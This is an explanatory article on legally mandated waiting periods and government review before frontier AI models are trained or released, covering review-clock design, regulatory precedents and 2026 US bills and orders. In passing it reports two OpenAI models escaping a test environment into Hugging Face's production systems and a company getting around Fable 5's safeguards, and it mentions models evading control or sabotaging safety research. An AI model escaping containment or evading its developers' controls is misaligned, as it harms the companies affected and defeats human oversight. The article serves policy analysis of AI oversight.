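# Mandated waiting periods before training or releasing a new frontier AI model

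## What a mandated waiting period is

A mandated waiting period is a legal rule that stops an AI developer from training or releasing its next frontier model until a set time has passed or a reviewer has approved the step. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) limit the term to highly capable models that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" matters because a regulator has to decide which models to cover before anyone knows what a new one can do. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulation, and they suggest the amount of computation used in training as a first stand-in.

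Other industries have long had rules of this kind. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug or a new type of airliner until a federal agency has cleared it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes applying the aviation procedure to AI, opens with the origin of the drug rule. In 1937 a manufacturer shipped a liquid strep medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before sale and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a drug. Amendments in 1962 extended that to 180 days.

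### Where a rule can stop a model

A training gate is a rule that bars a developer from starting a training run until it has met a condition or received permission. It applies at the planning stage, when the developer decides the model's size, its training data and the computing power it will use. There is no model to test yet, so the rule has to rely on forecasts. *Certified Safe* describes a scheme in which a firm planning a run above some large computing threshold would apply for a "Training Authorization". The application would include a timeline, estimates of how capability will grow during the run, and proof of the agreed safety and security measures.

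Training comes next. The model works through enormous quantities of text, learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and develops a broad ability that nobody specified in advance. By 2024 the most capable models cost over a hundred million dollars each to train, so stopping a run halfway is expensive. *Certified Safe* would let the run continue while the regulator and developer draw up the requirements that the finished model must meet and plan experiments to check each one.

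In post-training, the developer turns the raw model into a product by training it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. This can change the model's behaviour considerably, so a reviewer has reason to insist on reviewing the final version.

Then the company's own staff start using it, perhaps to write code or to run experiments for the next model. This is internal deployment, and a release hold (a waiting period between the end of training and release to customers or the public) does not cover it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described one of the two as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so a release hold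 would not have applied to it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, includes a rule for this stage that would make developers wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ended before using it in AI research.

A developer may next give the model to selected partners. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used it to find and fix bugs before its public release. A statute has to specify whether such limited access counts as "release", because that determines whether partners can use the model during the waiting period.

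Developers usually release a model to the public by keeping it on their own servers and giving customers access through an app or a programming interface. They can later withdraw a model released this way. Nolan notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls and then came back. A developer can instead release open weights, which means publishing the model's parameters for download, and nobody can undo that. A waiting period before an open-weights release is therefore the last point at which a government can act on the model itself.

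### Four ways to impose the wait

In the least restrictive version, the developer tells the government that it intends to release a model, then waits a fixed number of days. Officials may examine the model and may object. If they do nothing, the developer can release it when the period ends. The 1938 drug law worked roughly this way, since the FDA had to act within 60 days to keep a drug off the market.

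Approval review shifts the burden to the firm. *Certified Safe* describes a regime in which a firm may not market a product, or in some versions even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, which must be based on experiments that demonstrate safety. If the regulator doesn't respond, the model stays off the market. The review can therefore continue indefinitely unless the law sets a deadline (a review clock) and specifies what happens when it passes. If the law then allows release, approval review comes close to notification with more documentation.

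A licence covers a developer or a line of work, while an approval covers a single model. The company qualifies for the licence, operates under its conditions, and can lose it for breaking them. It may wait only once, at the start, and then train further models without a new delay. However, licensing proposals often require a test before each deployment, which makes an approval review part of the licence.

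A minimum interval is the shortest time the law allows between one model generation and the next, and no test result can shorten it. This makes the rule hard to dispute but blunt. It also needs a legal definition of "generation", which is harder to write than it sounds.

Proposals for waiting periods often suggest using the time for red-teaming and safety cases. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model cause harm or break its rules, in order to find its faults before other people do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer normally writes it, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it. Red-teaming results can serve as evidence in a safety case, but a list of failed attacks does not by itself show that the next attack will fail.

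### The pace such rules would meet

The length of a waiting period is hard to judge without knowing how often developers release new models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes release dates with its capabilities index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. The table lists two developers' main models from that index, leaving out smaller models and "Pro" variants. The gaps between releases are calculated from Epoch's dates.

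| OpenAI | Released | Days since previous | Anthropic | Released | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
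| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | | | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 |

A release hold delays models without spacing them out. If a law had put a 90-day hold on every model here, and the developers had finished them on the same dates, each model would have come out 90 days later, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would still have arrived 12 days apart because their holds would have overlapped. A 90-day minimum interval between releases would have spaced them out. Anthropic's seven releases span 383 days, and with that interval only five would have fit in the same period.

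Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 (149.8 against 150.0), while Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by about six points. A law that counted every new version number as a generation would have treated the two steps alike. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a 90-day delay corresponds to roughly three and a half points of progress, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

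The lead also moves quickly between models. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times. The median stay at the top in that period was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. These figures somewhat overstate how often the lead changed, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It says several stays would be moderately longer under a stricter test. Still, a 90-day hold on only one developer would have lasted longer than almost every lead in the series.

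### From the 2023 hearings to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different proposal to a US Senate subcommittee. His main idea, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, was a new regulator that would license work on AI beyond a set level of capability, enforce safety standards and be able to revoke licences. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he also wanted testing requirements before release. That summer Anderljung and colleagues listed licences for deployment, and potentially for development, among the ways to make developers comply with safety standards.

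In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body as the first of the framework's five pillars. Companies would have needed a licence to work on models at the level of GPT-4, and getting one would have required testing for potential harm before deployment, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Congress did not enact the framework. A year later *Certified Safe* stated that any firm in the United States was still free to train any model, of any size, at any time.

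By May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate, he was asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a remark Fortune (2025) contrasted with his appearance two years earlier. Demands from outside the companies grew stronger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories.

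On 28 July 2026, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in and Executive Order 14409 on frontier model security, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In the text, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter had 1,134 names at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 a week later, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Gottheimer's office.

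The letter does not propose a waiting period, and signing it did not amount to asking for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Some critics doubted the signatories' good faith. The Next Web quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as saying, "It is their company. They could just stop."

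### What waiting is for, and the objections to it

The signatories wrote that society may need extra time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". This covers several purposes. Anderljung and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, and a hold gives outsiders a chance to look for them before millions of people have access. A hold also leaves time to fix the faults that testers find, since finding one on the last day before launch does little good if the launch goes ahead. The rest of society can use the time to adapt too. For example, software companies can patch their systems before attackers get hold of a stronger model.

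AI Futures Project has the more ambitious aim of slowing the process by which AI systems help build their successors, to give safety research more time and delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage that research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds even the letter's wording too mild. In comments that thezvi reprinted, he argues that security measures and oversight would be futile against a machine that improves itself, and that the only good use of the time is to avoid building one.

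Mandated waiting periods face three recurring objections. The first is that developers learn by releasing one model and studying how people use it before they release a stronger one (iterative deployment), and a mandated delay postpones those lessons. The second is that developers elsewhere may not wait. The economist Christian Catalini asked the letter's signatories, as quoted by The Next Web, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The same worry applies between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among American developers that any lab would lose too much by slowing down alone. The third objection is specific to the United States. If the courts treat a model or its output as speech, a rule that forbids release without government permission may be a prior restraint, a bar on speech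 before it occurs, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

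## How a review clock starts, stops and expires

Two laws that each give a reviewer 30 days can delay a model by very different amounts. The delay depends on when the 30 days begin, what can interrupt them, and whether the developer may go ahead if the reviewer hasn't finished. American regulators have used review clocks in other industries for decades, and their rules differ on each of these points.

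### Three older clocks

A company that wants to test a new drug in people first sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold" or clears the trial sooner. The Code as updated to January 2025 has the same default, and the FDA must tell the company in writing the date it received the application. This clock applies only to testing, and approval for sale is a separate process.

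Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer). During that time, the agency handling the case can issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until the companies have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. Once the wait ends, the companies can close the deal unless the government persuades a court to stop them.

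The Toxic Substances Control Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to review a new chemical before anyone manufactures it, and the agency can add up to 90 more for good cause. Until 2016, a manufacturer could start production if the period ran out without EPA action. Congress then required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical, and production now can't begin until the agency has found that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk or has imposed restrictions. If the EPA misses the deadline, it normally has to refund the fee, but the manufacturer must still wait for its decision.

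| | New drug trial | Large merger | New chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when | FDA receives the file | Agencies receive completed forms | EPA receives a complete notice |
| Basic length | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| What lengthens it | A clinical hold | A second request | An extension of up to 90 days |
| If the reviewer is silent | The trial may start | The deal may close | The manufacturer keeps waiting |

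### Which models start the clock, and when

A law first has to identify the models it covers, usually by the amount of computation used to train them. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers know how much computation a run will use before it starts, which makes the rule predictable but also easy to avoid. They can plan a run that ends just under the threshold, use more efficient algorithms to get the same ability from less computation, or add the dangerous ability afterwards through post-training that uses little computation. Merger regulators faced a similar problem and adopted a rule that disregards any arrangement a company makes to avoid filing. An AI law could likewise add together training runs that a developer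 had split up.

A trigger based on capability is closer to the risk, but someone has to measure the capability. A developer that runs the first tests can test lightly and report nothing alarming, while officials who run them against secret criteria can subject any model they like to review. De Mooy would publish the capability categories and the standard of proof but keep the tests classified. The government took this approach to export controls on encryption, publishing the bit lengths that triggered them but not its methods.

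The event that starts the clock matters as much as the trigger. If the clock starts on notice, a developer can submit a two-page form and use up the review period before sending the documents. If it starts only when the file is complete, reviewers can prolong the wait by reporting a missing document late in the process. Even a complete file may not be enough for an AI review, because testers need to run the model. A developer could make their access so slow or restricted that the period ends before they have learned much. The safest starting point is probably the day when reviewers have both the file and working access, with a short deadline for them to list anything missing. De Mooy found that the government's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did not define when the clock started or what grounds would justify extending it.

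Companies can also face a long wait before a short review clock starts. In 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot programme to speed up first trials in people. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* describes the pilot as more about what happens before the 30-day review than the review itself. Companies unsure what the agency expects may run studies earlier than they need to. Under the pilot, the FDA would review parts of an application as the company completed them. Reviewers of AI models could similarly test intermediate versions of a model during training, though they would have to repeat some tests on the final one.

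### Pausing, extending and restarting

A clinical hold is an order that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one under way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), comments that the FDA sends without such an order are "solely advisory", so officials have to issue a hold to stop a trial and can't do it by expressing vague concern.

Once the FDA orders a hold, however, the wait can last well beyond 30 days. The FDA's procedure gives it 30 days to explain the hold in writing, and another 30 to reply once the company has responded to every deficiency. Congress wrote the second period into statute in 1997, and it runs from the day the agency receives a complete response, according to the Federal Register (1998). If the FDA orders a hold on day 30, explains it on day 60 and gets a complete response the same day, it has until day 90 to reply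 without missing a deadline. Even then, the hold may not end, because the procedure of the FDA's biologics centre lets officials continue it if they find new deficiencies in the company's response. A regulator of AI models with the same power could keep a model off the market indefinitely by raising its questions one at a time.

The agency reviewing a merger decides how much to ask for in a second request, so a large enough request in effect extends the review by many months, even though the companies control how fast they answer. The American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress, would instead set a limit of 30 days plus a possible 30 more. A fixed cap like this is easy to understand, but reviewers and companies can agree to go around it. Merging companies sometimes withdraw their notification and refile it, which gives the agency a fresh 30 days and may spare them a second request. Chemical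 manufacturers can ask the EPA to suspend its clock. These extensions are formally voluntary, but a company that expects a refusal has little reason to insist on the deadline. A law meant to set a true maximum therefore has to count agreed extensions too.

Developers keep changing an AI model until the day they release it, whereas a chemical under review mostly stays the same. Regulators therefore have to decide which changes to a model restart the clock. If no change restarts it, a developer can submit a version without the worrying abilities and add them once the review is under way. If every change restarts it and a tester finds a serious flaw on day 20, the developer has to choose between fixing the flaw and releasing on time.

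The remedy is to restart the clock only for changes that matter, but nobody has yet defined which changes those are. In its June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, which Khan (2026) goes through in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI asks for "clear thresholds" for when later versions need a new evaluation but doesn't propose any. Whatever the threshold, a developer could divide a large change into several small ones, so reviewers would have to compare each version with the last one they examined, not the one just before it. A developer could also connect an unchanged model to new tools or other models. De Mooy argues that risk increasingly arises from such combinations, which a review of single models would miss. Under a rough equivalent in chemical law, a manufacturer has to file a new 90-day notice before putting a known chemical to a use that the EPA has designated a "significant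 new use."

### Who decides, and what silence means

At the FDA, only the director or acting director of a review division can impose or lift a clinical hold, and the agency bars them from delegating that power. A company that disagrees with a hold raises the matter with the division first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can then take a procedural complaint to an ombudsman or, in a scientific dispute, suggest that the FDA consult outside experts. These rules make it hard for a junior reviewer to block a trial alone, and they give a company a way to contest a hold without asking a senator to intervene.

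De Mooy wants AI reviews to end in one of five decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. Each decision would come with written reasons and a right of appeal. Without a fixed list of outcomes, officials can let a review continue undecided while a well-connected developer negotiates directly with the White House.

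What happens when a review deadline expires determines who bears the burden of a slow review. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the public would bear it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, developers could release without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, since "the consequence of the regulator being too busy is that the model ships". She suggests a time-limited extension instead.

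De Mooy also wants release by default, but for nearly the opposite reason. She worries that officials could hold a model back without ever having to justify it. Under her proposal, the government could continue a restriction after the deadline only if it invoked a defined legal authority and stated its grounds.

Both defaults can be abused. Under release by default, developers can submit several models at once, or send the reviewer more documents in the last week than it can read. The reviewer can respond by ordering a hold on day 29 as a precaution, which in practice makes hold the default. Under hold by default, a reviewer can block a model simply by not deciding, which leaves the developer with no decision to appeal. The developer might sue over the delay, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, courts can compel only actions that the law requires, and will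 dismiss a suit where Congress left the matter to the agency's discretion. So a statute with this default should require the reviewer to decide by a set date. Prior restraint law may also require a time limit.

A law can set different defaults for different cases, as the drug rules do. Ordinary drug trials may start when the 30 days run out, but under the Code of Federal Regulations, emergency trials on patients who cannot give consent need written FDA authorization first. The agency still has to answer within 30 days. An AI law could similarly allow release by default for models that stay on the developer's servers and require a hold by default for open-weights releases, which are irreversible.

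### A worked example

Suppose a developer submits a hypothetical model, Heron, on 1 March under a law with a 30-day review clock. The file lacks the results of the biological-weapons tests, which the developer supplies on 11 March. On 21 March, day 20, the developer retrains the model to repair a fault. Assume the reviewer has no objection to Heron but always takes all the time allowed. The developer may release Heron on the day the clock runs out or, if the law requires approval, on the day approval arrives.

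| What the law says about the clock | Release by default | Hold by default, reviewer takes 30 days | Hold by default, reviewer takes 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on notice, ignores the modification | 31 March | 31 March | 15 April |
| Starts on the complete file, ignores the modification | 10 April | 10 April | 25 April |
| Starts on the complete file, restarts on modification | 20 April | 20 April | 5 May |

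Under the strictest version, the earliest release date is 20 April if the default is release. If the default is hold, the date is the same when the reviewer is punctual and 5 May when the review takes 45 days, and there is no release date if the reviewer never decides. The two defaults differ only when the reviewer is late, but the rules on starting and restarting the clock move the date by 20 days even when everyone is on time. The developer's repair of the fault accounts for ten of those days. If the developer had never supplied the missing test results, release by default would not have helped under either of the stricter rules, because the clock would never have started.

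### Penalties, and what deadlines do to reviewers

A clock also needs a penalty for developers who ignore it. Companies that close a merger too early face a civil fine for each day of the violation, which inflation adjustments have raised above $50,000. At $50,000 a day, releasing a model 90 days early would cost $4.5 million, which is small next to the cost of training a leading model, so a developer could treat the fine as the price of releasing early. The government can also break up a completed merger, but there is no equivalent remedy for open weights. De Mooy points out that Executive Order 14409 cannot create new penalties by itself, because those need authority from a law passed by Congress.

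Congress can also penalise the reviewer for missing a deadline, and the best-known evidence on the effects comes from drug approvals. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline for ordinary drugs was 12 months at first and 10 after 1997, and for priority drugs it is six. If the FDA is late, the drug stays off the market, but the agency risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

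In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had severe safety problems, against 3% of the others. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the near-deadline drugs included Vioxx, a painkiller that came off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

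The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready.

Carpenter published corrected numbers that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives them as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline against 5% of 226 others, for approvals between 1993 and 2005. He admitted missing "four or five" black-box warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The percentages amount to about 13 drugs against 11, so a few errors could noticeably change the result. The two sides also seem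 to have counted approvals differently, since 88 out of 314 is far from a vast majority.

A later, larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by examining the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance that a drug still under review would win approval was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak moved with it, which is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

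Carpenter and colleagues then compared drugs cleared in the last two months before a deadline with the rest, using 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Their statistical model adjusted for factors including the disease, the year of submission, priority status and the company's experience. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the harm came at the end of the review, when officials hurried through labelling and plans for managing a drug's risks.

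This second result is much less secure. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-ran the analysis after correcting what they describe as clear errors in the data and adding omitted confounding variables. They found the link with safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so he was hardly neutral, but Carpenter had already conceded some errors, and safety withdrawals are rare enough for a few cases to affect the result. There is good evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, but it remains unclear whether the bunched decisions are worse.

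A late FDA review costs the agency money, but the drug stays off the market. If an AI review clock ended in release by default, a late review would put the model on sale, so reviewers would have reason to rush or to order a hold they could not yet justify. If Carpenter and colleagues are right about where the damage occurs, the last days of the clock are also the worst time to settle a model's safeguards. A law could reserve a separate period for that after testing ends.

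## Government review before release: the 2026 order and the bills

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to wait before releasing a model. The closest measure in force in December 2026 is an executive order that invites developers to show certain models to the government before release. Several bills and proposals would go further. They differ on who examines a model, what the developer hands over, how long the examiner has, and whether anyone can block the release.

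### A voluntary 30 days

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified benchmarks of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

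A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order gives officials up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with partners, though some reports describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a developer could release the model to the public a day after the partners received it, or six months after. The 30-day maximum followed bargaining over 90 and 14 days. There is no minimum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still comply.

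Officials can't refuse a release under this arrangement. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the review is voluntary and not a waiting period. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Agencies also must fund the work from existing budgets, and they have not published the framework that was supposed to supply the details.

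### A compulsory 30 or 60 days

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said on the day of the signing that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. In September he announced the American AI Security Act, which would keep the NSA as reviewer but make the review compulsory. He introduced the bill on 10 November with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

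Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for serious cyber threats, as under the order. It would also check whether the model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which the agency is less obviously suited to judge.

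The review would take 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. This comes close to a veto, because the agency could recommend a safeguard that the developer doesn't know how to build. If the government misses its deadline, however, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

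The bill would therefore hold a model's release but allow it by default once the hold ended, and the amount of review would depend on the NSA's capacity. Four of the five gaps between OpenAI's main releases from August 2025 to April 2026 were shorter than 60 days. If each of those models had needed a review, and the NSA had used the full 60 days before each release, it would have been reviewing two OpenAI models at once for about 80 days of that period, in addition to any models from other developers. Gottheimer believes private testers can help developers but cannot replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Under the bill, the NSA would have to supply that capacity.

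### Powers to halt a model without a prior review

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains no waiting period before release. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It would require a developer to publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model "before, or concurrently with," deploying it. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk.

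A larger developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Before developing or deploying a frontier model, it would have to file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department listing its owners and contact details. The bill does not make this filing depend on any judgement about safety.

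The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor with a federal licence. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. It would report at least every six months, but the bill doesn't tie those reports to releases. At Anthropic's recent pace, several models could come out between reports.

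The bill would, however, allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

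The word "imminent" restricts this power less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the risk has to be present but the harm does not, so a model with a dangerous ability might qualify long before anyone tried to use that ability. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly.

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary could issue the order first. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A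 final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

A model could therefore be kept off the market for 135 days before the first renewal, more than twice the longest review under Gottheimer's bill. A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. Any other challenge would have to wait for the final order, which could take 45 days. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over a full 90-day order, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

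Unlike a release hold, this power covers internal use, so the Secretary could have applied it to the unreleased OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. An order would also apply to later models that the developer trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, which would stop it from moving the same abilities into a new model.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any other restriction based on that ground. Officials could still cite a different reason, such as ordinary export control, and the dispute would then be over whether it was their real motive.

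Anthropic has drafted a bill that would move the decision to a court. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October, independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

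The FRONTIER Act lets the government issue an order first and has the developer contest it afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before it can halt a model, so a dangerous model could stay in use during the dispute. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause, since the federal government forced it to withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

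The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that preceded it by days, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing.

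### Proposals for a compulsory pass

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, argues in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that bills like the FRONTIER Act leave out the main step. He says the bill never requires anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. He wants a mandatory review to make that decision, and a model that failed would stay off the market.

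Sexton bases his case largely on the June export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5. The order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, faced no such order. He supports the comparison with a web article about the two models' coding skills, which is weak evidence that they were equally dangerous. But his broader point doesn't depend on the comparison, because the administration lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed, so customers and competitors couldn't learn what a safe model would look like.

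Sexton suggests two possible reviewers. One is CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department. It could easily consult classified information, but it answers to the White House and has a budget of only $15 million, which he would raise to at least $100 million a year. The other is the licensed private auditors from the FRONTIER Act, who would be further from political pressure but paid by the companies they judge. He wants any decision to block a model to be "time-bound" but sets no deadline for the review itself. That is a serious omission in a proposal for mandatory approval, especially since he warns that agencies can take years while developers release models every few months.

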